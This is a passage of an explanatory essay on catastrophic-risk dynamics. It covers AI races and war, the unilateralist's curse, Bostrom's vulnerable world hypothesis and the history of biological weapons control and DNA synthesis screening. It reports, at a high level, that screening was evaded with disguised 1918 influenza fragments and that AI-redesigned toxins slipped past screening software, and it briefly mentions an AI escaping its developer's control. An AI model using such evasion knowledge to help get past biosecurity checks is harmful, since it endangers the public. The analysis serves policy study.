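The LessWrong forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Fearon himself is less worried. His 2025 RAND essay argues that even a large AI lead would not let one nuclear power safely invade another or coerce it over its vital interests. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade, and much faster economic growth from AI would not change that.

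A state could escape this vulnerability only if its AI could disarm its rival in a first strike or stop nearly every nuclear weapon from reaching its territory. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. To disarm its rival, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same time, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could test. The rival could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or deliver bombs without missiles, for instance by smuggling them. Nuclear states would still compete, but the outcome would depend heavily on which side was willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war.

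He also expects power to shift more slowly than AI capabilities. If an AI system designed a better drone swarm, a country would still have to build factories, settle disputes over money and procedures, and train its forces. Molecular manufacturing could shorten the production stage, if anyone ever built it, but the political and military decisions would remain. In the 1995 model, such delays would make the shift more gradual and leave more time for bargaining.

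Fearon allows for some exceptions. AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent, or make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more effective by improving the targeting of American forces in the region. If only one state could remove hostile software from its own military systems and disable its enemy's systems, it might briefly gain a large conventional advantage. Nuclear deterrence also does not remove the danger of an AI escaping its developer's control, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that subject. His essay therefore weakens the argument for sabotage based on fear of domination much more than the argument based on fear of an uncontrolled AI.

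*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons why a state might or might not attack a rival that is close to superintelligence. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or doubt that an attack could eliminate the rival's programme. It is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

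### When leaders get the odds wrong

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a technology matter more to deterrence than what it can do. In the numerical example, B has no reason to attack if A's chance of winning will rise only to 55 percent, but B will attack if it wrongly expects that chance to rise to 90 percent.

A state may find it hard to correct such a mistake. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and explaining its plans would have made them less likely to work. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A country could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its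 systems.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten the period in which states misread each other. Openness would help reduce misreading, but speed could worsen the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, both states know exactly how power will shift, and B still attacks if the shift is too large and sudden. More accurate information prevents an attack only when the real shift is smaller than the declining state feared.

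Mueller assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that countries will need more than a few years to adopt it widely. A shorter timetable would leave less room for reassurance. Even then, China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and try to apply them better. In that case, sabotaging the leader would destroy something China hoped to use. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power when its rival is insecure, although AI companies have strong reasons to make large claims to attract investment.

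## Why does risk rise with the number of people who can act alone?

A government can threaten a rival state or sabotage its laboratories because it knows who the rival is, but it has no such target when thousands of strangers can each use a dangerous technology alone. The risk then depends on how many people have the capability and how likely each is to cause a disaster through malice, carelessness or bad judgement.

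Suppose that N people can each cause a disaster, that each does so in a given year with probability p, and that they do not influence one another. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the risk for the year is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 in 100,000, the risk grows with N as follows:

| People able to act | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
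| 100,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

While the yearly risk of disaster is small, it is roughly the number of people who can act alone multiplied by each person's chance of causing one, so twice as many people means twice the risk. When there are very many such people, even a large improvement in behaviour achieves little. If each of a million people became ten times less likely to cause a disaster, with their yearly chance falling from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the overall risk would still be 63 percent a year. To keep it to 1 percent, each person's chance would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

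In the race models, an extra competitor raises the risk by making the others less careful. Here the others behave as before, and the risk rises only because one more person might act.

### How long could a civilisation last?

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this formula to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members can end it. Sotos, a physician, counts every person, group or state that controls the means to do so, and assumes that the first use always succeeds. The chance that civilisation has ended reaches 50 percent after about

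0.7/(Np) years,

and it reaches 1 percent about 70 times sooner.

Sotos sets N at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have a median survival of 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance of ending it must then stay below about 1 in 2,900. Biotechnology could push N much higher. Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.6 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, but thinks a few innovations could quickly raise N to 10,000.

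| People able to act | Yearly chance for each | Risk reaches 1 percent after | Risk reaches 50 percent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 years | 700 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 7 months | 39 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 5 weeks | 7 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 10 years | 700 years |

The figure of a million comes from a scenario in which hospitals worldwide employ people to write genetic programs for individual patients and deliver them in viruses. Sotos suspects that human nature makes a p as low as 1 in a billion impossible for so large a group. If N grows by 1 percent a year, median survival falls from 600 years to about 190.

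The database gives a rough idea of N but no estimate of p, which Sotos assumes. If p were 100 times lower, the lifespans he calculates would rise from centuries to tens of thousands of years. He also uses the model to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations, since only one in 10²⁴ would last 80 times the median. In one of his examples, this requires N and p to stay constant for about 56,000 years, which is much harder to believe than a forecast for the next few decades.

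### Why good intentions are not enough

Sotos's p covers folly and accident as well as malice. But even when everyone is careful and wants the best for all, a harmful act becomes more likely as more people gain the ability to take it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the unilateralist's curse. In one example, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead.

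In their model, an act has a true value V to everyone, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of N judges sees this value plus a random error of their own, and acts if the total is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is below x. A judge correctly refrains from a harmful act with probability F(−V), so the chance that at least one judge acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value V is −1, a judge acts only after overestimating it by more than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time.

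| Judges | Chance that someone acts if V is −1 | Chance that someone acts if V is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 90% |

The judges' estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic judge decides what happens. The highest estimate tends to be further above the truth when there are more judges. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value is likely to buy it.

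In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although every government that knew the mechanism had kept it secret. The magazine's staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication did more harm than good. Scientists face the same kind of choice when they decide whether to publish dangerous biological research.

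### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could act alone for the common good should make themselves less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards acting. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

People can reduce this risk by sharing their evidence before deciding. If five judges average their estimates instead of each acting on their own, the chance that they carry out an act worth −1 falls from 58 percent to about 1 percent. But sharing may be unsafe when the evidence is the dangerous information.

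A judge who cannot consult the others can still take their likely decisions into account. The judge's own choice matters only if everybody else has decided against acting, so each judge should ask what the act is probably worth given that they are the most optimistic person in the group. In one calculation, the values of possible acts vary around zero as widely as the judges' errors do. Each of four judges should then act only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. The chance that someone carries out an act worth −1 falls from 50 to 9 percent, while an act worth +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time.

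Finally, people can keep their own opinion but defer to a law, an institution or a vote. A majority vote among five judges approves the act worth −1 only 3 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity would go too far, because the curse also applies to vetoes. If any of the five can block an act worth +1, there is a 58 percent chance that somebody will.

The main objection to conformity is that it would also have blocked valuable dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the American position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most other people with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget those who did harm. The vote could also include outsiders, many of whom might have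 supported Ellsberg. And if past societies punished independent thinking too heavily, the curse may have partly offset this, though that benefit would shrink as science came to reward originality.

These replies do not settle how much dissent a society should give up. The case for conformity is strongest when an act could do vast and irreversible harm, and much weaker for a leak that mainly embarrasses a government.

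A vote among only those who can do an experiment favours the optimists, because people who thought it too dangerous may never have learned how to do it. The principle also restrains only people who care about the common good.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considered what happens when some people do not care about the common good. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

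Bostrom asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb could be made from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have tried to keep the method secret, but others would have discovered it. Governments could not have removed all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom thinks this was luck.

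His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
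- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the world economy shrinking by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Because the hypothesis has no deadline, a long period of safety could not refute it.

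He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes", made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors gain from an enormously destructive act | A "safe first strike", because submarines are easy to find and the attacker escapes retaliation |
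| Type-2b | A great many people gain from acts that each do a little damage | "Worse global warming", with a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people miss | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that turns the planet into another form of matter |

People can overlook a hidden danger, as American scientists did before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. They expected an explosion of about 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

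Whether lone attackers could devastate civilisation depends on how destructive a weapon is as well as how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Halving that number would help less than the formula for independent actors suggests, because 4,000 would still be far too many if one attacker is enough. Since nobody knows how destructive a future weapon would be, he guesses that halving the residual might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent.

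He also rejects halting all technology, which he considers nearly impossible and itself disastrous. People could instead slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but he thinks this would only delay a danger with no adequate defence.

General protection would need two changes. The first is preventive policing, which would let states catch almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI flagging suspicious activity to human officers. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

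Global governance would restrain states, which policing within each country cannot do. An easily made pathogen would require both policing and global governance, because a terrorist could work in any country that refused to monitor its citizens. This is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor.

### Are the actors really independent?

The formula for independent actors can overstate the risk, because people share the same technology and may all fail together. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a feared weapon cannot work at all. If it can, each of a million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. The average chance per person is then 1 in 100,000, but the risk for the year is 10 percent, not the nearly 100 percent that the formula gives.

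Sotos claims that any spread in p around the same average makes survival less likely. This is true of known differences between people. In a group of 100,000, disaster is certain if one person is sure to act and the rest never would, but its chance is 63 percent if everyone has the average p of 1 in 100,000. The claim is wrong about uncertainty that applies to everyone at once, as in the example of the weapon that may not work, so his model does not always give the best case for a given average.

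Well-meaning judges don't err independently either, because they read the same papers and trust the same experts. If half the variance of each judge's error is shared, the chance that at least one of twenty carries out an act worth −1 drops from 97 to about 65 percent. The unilateralist's curse disappears only if they all make exactly the same error.

If civilisation survives one person's attack, the attack can also change what others do. Bostrom expects that a first attack with an easy weapon would give more people the idea. But a limited attack would also give governments a reason to restrict materials and watch suspects. Sotos leaves such limited attacks out of his model.

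A person who wants to cause a disaster must also know how. Suppose that one person in a million wants to and one in 10,000 has the skill. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.8 in a population of 8 billion. If skilled people are also ten times less likely than others to want a disaster, the expected number falls to 0.08. If better tools then gave the skill to one person in 100, it would rise to about eight.

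Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, but Bostrom notes that no group other than a state seems ever to have had a nuclear weapon. Such groups' lack of skill has therefore protected others, but this protection weakens as a technology gets easier to use. While only specialists in certain laboratories can use a technology, screening them could noticeably reduce the risk.

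### Do defences keep up?

A defence that stops most attacks has the same effect as a lower p. If a million people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking in a year, the world should expect ten attacks a year. If a defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each attack, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 10 percent. If it has a 99.9 percent chance, the yearly risk falls to about 1 percent.

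Sotos doubts that biological defences could be so good. Unless people had received a vaccine in advance, health authorities would have to detect the attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease took hold. Attackers could then switch to something else. Changing two letters of the influenza A genome gives about 880 million variants, although only a tiny share would work and differ enough to matter.

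Defenders can also benefit from better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. In their model of hacking, a program has v unknown flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and repairs D. The searches are independent, so the attacker can expect to have

A(v − D)/v

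flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows:

| Flaws each side finds | Average number only the attacker has | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

More effort helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but later it helps the defender, who runs out of flaws to repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, in which a large enough army can defend its whole border. The defender's later advantage may not help against a catastrophe that needs only one flaw. The attacker's average number of flaws peaks halfway, but the last column shows that the chance of having at least one stays at 90 percent or more until the defender has found them all.

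The pattern also holds only if the defender can cover every route of attack. Missile defence probably cannot do this. If each interceptor stops its target 90 percent of the time, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let one missile through on average, and 1,000 facing 1,000 let through 100.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, but their reasoning suggests that vaccines made for one strain at a time would leave gaps for attackers to find. Better air filtration, which Bostrom lists among the technologies worth promoting, could block many airborne agents without anyone having to identify them first, but it wouldn't protect against diseases that spread by other routes.

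*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and wars are large. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. That last result offers little reassurance about lone attackers, because even a short attack with a contagious disease could kill enormous numbers of people.

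### Could the cure be worse?

Preventive policing and a powerful global authority could cause a catastrophe of their own. Bostrom concedes much of this case. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. If followers of a harmful ideology took over a world government, there might be no other country left to show a better way. He also quotes Sanchez's 2013 warning that an architecture of surveillance would be hard to dismantle even if the government had used it lawfully for years. Intrusive policing might also radicalise some of the people it was supposed to stop.

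Concentrating power leaves fewer people able to cause a disaster, but makes everyone depend on the few who hold it. For example, if a global surveillance system had a 0.2 percent chance each year of producing a permanent tyranny, the chance over a century would be about 18 percent.

Bostrom replies mainly that governments would need years to build a reliable system, but a new discovery might give them only days or hours. They could build the system in advance and barely use it. To prevent abuse, it could require several independent parties to approve each use and could reveal only the information needed. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic, and so reduce the overall risk of tyranny. Even if that risk rose, he thinks the protection might be worth it.

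Whether to build the surveillance system in advance depends on how likely the danger is. Suppose that an easy weapon would create a 1 percent yearly risk of devastation and that surveillance would remove four fifths of this risk. Suppose also that the system would carry a 0.2 percent yearly chance of permanent tyranny, which would be half as bad as devastation. Building it in advance is then worthwhile only if the chance that such a weapon will appear is above 12.5 percent, or above 25 percent if tyranny would be as bad as devastation. Nobody knows the true values, and Bostrom gives no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He suggests that efforts to reduce the risk might start with narrower measures where a black ball seems most likely, such as tracking key biological equipment and checking the people who work in sensitive laboratories.

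## What have biological weapons and risky research shown about restraint?

States, scientists and companies have tried to restrain dangerous biology for more than fifty years without anything like Bostrom's surveillance system. Some faced a rival, some could act alone, and some sold to customers who could try another supplier. Their choices only partly test several of the models, because people who secretly break a promise try to leave no record.

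### The country that stopped first

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes the announcement as highly unusual and unexpected. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972.

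Nixon's advisers saw several reasons for the United States to give up biological weapons first. Weather makes germs unreliable on a battlefield, and disease works too slowly to halt an army. The United States could already answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A country in this position does better by holding back whatever its rival does, so it is not in a prisoner's dilemma, where stopping first would be a mistake.

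Soviet leaders made the opposite choice, perhaps because their payoffs were different. In this invented example, the American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Soviet Union holds back | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| United States arms | −1, −3 | −4, −1 |

Whatever the other side does, the United States gains 1 unit by holding back and the Soviet Union gains 2 by arming. The equilibrium is therefore the top right cell, where the United States holds back and the Soviet Union arms. The United States needs no treaty to hold back in this game, but its restraint does not lead the Soviet Union to do the same. Only a penalty could do that. If the Soviet Union would lose 10 units when exposed, it still gains on average by arming secretly as long as the chance of exposure is below 20 percent.

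### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, did little to raise that chance. Britain's draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but Leitenberg reports that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text. The treaty, which took effect in March 1975, bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or transferring biological weapons.

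At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it was by far the largest and most sophisticated that any country has run. It had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war with the United States seemed near.

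Historians still do not know why Soviet leaders wanted all this. Leitenberg found no evidence of a missile that could carry the weapons to the continental United States, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The Soviet Union may have been in a stag hunt and believed that the Americans were cheating. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false reports about American weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme continued, and they stopped only in mid-1971.

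Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas gave this idea some support in their history of the programme, which argued that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). In 2014, however, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the American deception had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right, since a false belief might have enlarged one part of a programme that would have existed anyway. The Central Committee papers that historians have obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision.

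An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. Much stronger evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. By then, the Soviet Union had been violating the treaty for more than fourteen years.

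Exposure did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government to close it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and Russia agreed to open its military sites, but talks on how to do so ended in 1996 without agreement. In the example above, even certain exposure deters nobody if the resulting penalty is less than 2 units. Western governments were also dealing with Gorbachev on other matters, including German reunification, and were unlikely to jeopardise them over biological weapons.

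### Why is a biological treaty so hard to check?

Scientists have to grow a pathogen to test a vaccine against it, and they may also study how an enemy could spread it so that they can prepare for an attack. A weapons laboratory does the same things, often with the same equipment, and differs mainly in what its managers intend. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. American officials considered both projects defensive and legal, though they would probably have been alarmed to find either one in Russia.

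This resemblance produces false alarms. Suppose that 2 of 100 laboratories are hiding weapons work, and that inspectors recognise 90 percent of the guilty ones but wrongly suspect 10 percent of the innocent. On average, they will suspect 1.8 guilty laboratories and 9.8 innocent ones, so only about 16 percent of their suspicions will be correct, and an accused government can plausibly deny the charge.

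From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have introduced declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the protocol would not catch cheats but would put biodefence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets at risk. Negotiators also disagreed over export controls and other issues, but the American rejection ended the talks.

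The American objection was reasonable for brief visits to declared sites, but it is weaker against inspectors with wider powers. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported more material for growing bacteria than it could explain. In July 1995, Iraq admitted producing biological agents for attack, and it admitted more after a senior official defected the following month. But Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and few countries would accept such inspections voluntarily.

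Countries reopened the question of verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft report, but Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States also questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification measures.

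The draft would create bodies to advise on science and to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. It also proposes another working group, open to all member countries, to discuss verification. In August 2026, delegates were still arguing about whether anything the group discussed could be binding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that transfer controls remained deeply contested. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, and others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

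By the end of that session, negotiators had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That percentage is a poor guide to how close they were to a deal, because the remaining passages were the hardest and no country has to honour its agreement on one part if the whole report fails. An earlier session had ended in December 2025 without a final report. Negotiators have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini warned that the whole process could implode if they do not agree. Even if they do, the convention would still have no inspections for now.

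### When could scientists hold one another back?

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. Few laboratories could do such work, many of their leaders knew one another, and most relied on public money. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory kept to the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for more dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded.

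The pause resembled a stag hunt. A scientist who waits loses little if everyone else waits too, but may lose a discovery if a rival carries on. The pause also lasted only about seven months, so scientists had little temptation to break it. Compliance slipped when a famous result was at stake. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

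The Asilomar conference dealt with accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, which was a large omission. Leitenberg describes how the Soviet programme after 1972 set out to use the new techniques discussed at Asilomar to make pathogens more effective as weapons.

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between humans. In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that made a form that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn whether the virus could start a pandemic. After the teams had their results, an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the methods. In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments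 and later extended it to about a year.

The pause held because few laboratories did the work and their leaders had signed it. The attempt to keep the methods secret failed. A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, made up largely of flu researchers, favoured publishing the papers in full. The advisory board reversed its position after seeing revised versions, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case, and both papers appeared by June. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, the people best placed to judge an experiment were also most likely to think it worthwhile. The Dutch government had some power to stop publication because it required Fouchier to get an export licence, but it granted one.

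Scientists could stop and restart their experiments, but nobody could take back the information in published papers. A pause on experiments can hold while everyone able to do them takes part, but a pause on publication fails permanently once one person releases the information. This makes a publication pause closer to a problem of unilateral action than to a stag hunt.

A Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans rebuilt the horsepox virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier, and published the work in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that scientists believe has disappeared from nature. An American drug company paid for the research, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also argued that people needed to know such a synthesis was possible. Critics replied that safer vaccines already existed, and that the paper could help somebody recreate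 smallpox, which WHO's vaccination campaign had eradicated by 1980.

The experiment needed only one team to do it, one sponsor to fund it and one journal to publish it, so the outcome would have been the same even if every other virologist had refused to take part. American rules on dual-use research covered federally funded work, so they did not apply to a privately funded project in Canada. Evans had told a WHO advisory committee about the result in 2016, but the committee had no power to stop publication.

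Mirror life is the only one of these cases in which the warning came long before anyone could create the danger. Many of the molecules in living cells can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism, which they thought was at least a decade away, might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and might have few natural predators. They said researchers should not create mirror bacteria, and funders should not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

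Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. The proposal was discussed at meetings in several countries in 2025. For a scientist who shares the fear, this is the game called harmony, because building the organism is a bad choice even if nobody else holds back. Scientists also give up little by holding back, since no laboratory is close to success and the proposal still allows work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. They have therefore had little temptation to break the promise. It will be harder to keep if methods that would help build mirror cells spread to hundreds of laboratories, because scientists at one of them might think the danger is exaggerated.

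### One careless seller

Evans's team could buy its DNA by post from companies that make genetic sequences to order. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is a weakest-link problem, because if nine companies refuse a buyer and a tenth fills the order, the nine have paid for checks that didn't prevent the sale.

Suppose a refused buyer approaches ten companies, each of which independently has a 90 percent chance of stopping the order. The chance that at least one sells is 65 percent. If each company's chance of stopping the order rises to 99 percent, the chance of a sale is still about 10 percent. Companies could improve these odds by warning one another about suspicious customers, but they would have to share information they usually keep private.

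The sellers' incentives can be modelled in the same way as the races. Suppose screening costs a company 1 unit, and the company receives a benefit worth 10 units if every seller screens but nothing if any seller fails to. Universal screening and no screening are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. With one other seller, a company should screen if it is more than 10 percent confident that the other will. With twenty others, each has to be at least 89 percent likely to screen. If the benefit to the company is below 1 unit, because most of the victims of an attack would be strangers, no company will screen for profit alone, even if it trusts all the others to screen.

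Some companies have screened orders anyway. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, have agreed to common standards and estimate that they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That share is a poor measure of safety, because a malicious buyer can order from suppliers outside the consortium. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of them filled the order. The fragments were harmless by themselves, and turning them into a virus would have required expert skill, so the test showed that screening was easy to evade but not that a novice could have exploited the gaps.

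Screening software also has to keep up with new designs. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening programs missed many of the new versions. After the team worked with suppliers on a fix, the programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the toxins.

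A law could remove the cost advantage of sellers that don't screen DNA orders, but governments have moved slowly. A 2024 American framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, starting in spring 2025. It would not have covered purchases made with private money. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed in August without a new version. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in a Biotech Act that still needed approval from the European Parliament and member governments. In early 2026, two American senators, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill that would make screening mandatory for sellers in the United States. A national law would still not cover foreign sellers or machines that let laboratories print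 their own DNA.

### Access is not ability

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had no interest in restraint. It had a great deal of money, its own laboratories and scientifically trained members, including a former graduate student in virology. Between 1990 and 1995, it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died in these attempts. The anthrax it released in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

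The cult had more success with chemical weapons. It killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and thirteen in its attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It had the will and the money to make biological weapons, but failed because it lacked the skill. Secrecy made it harder to fix mistakes, because its scientists could not ask outside experts what they were doing wrong.

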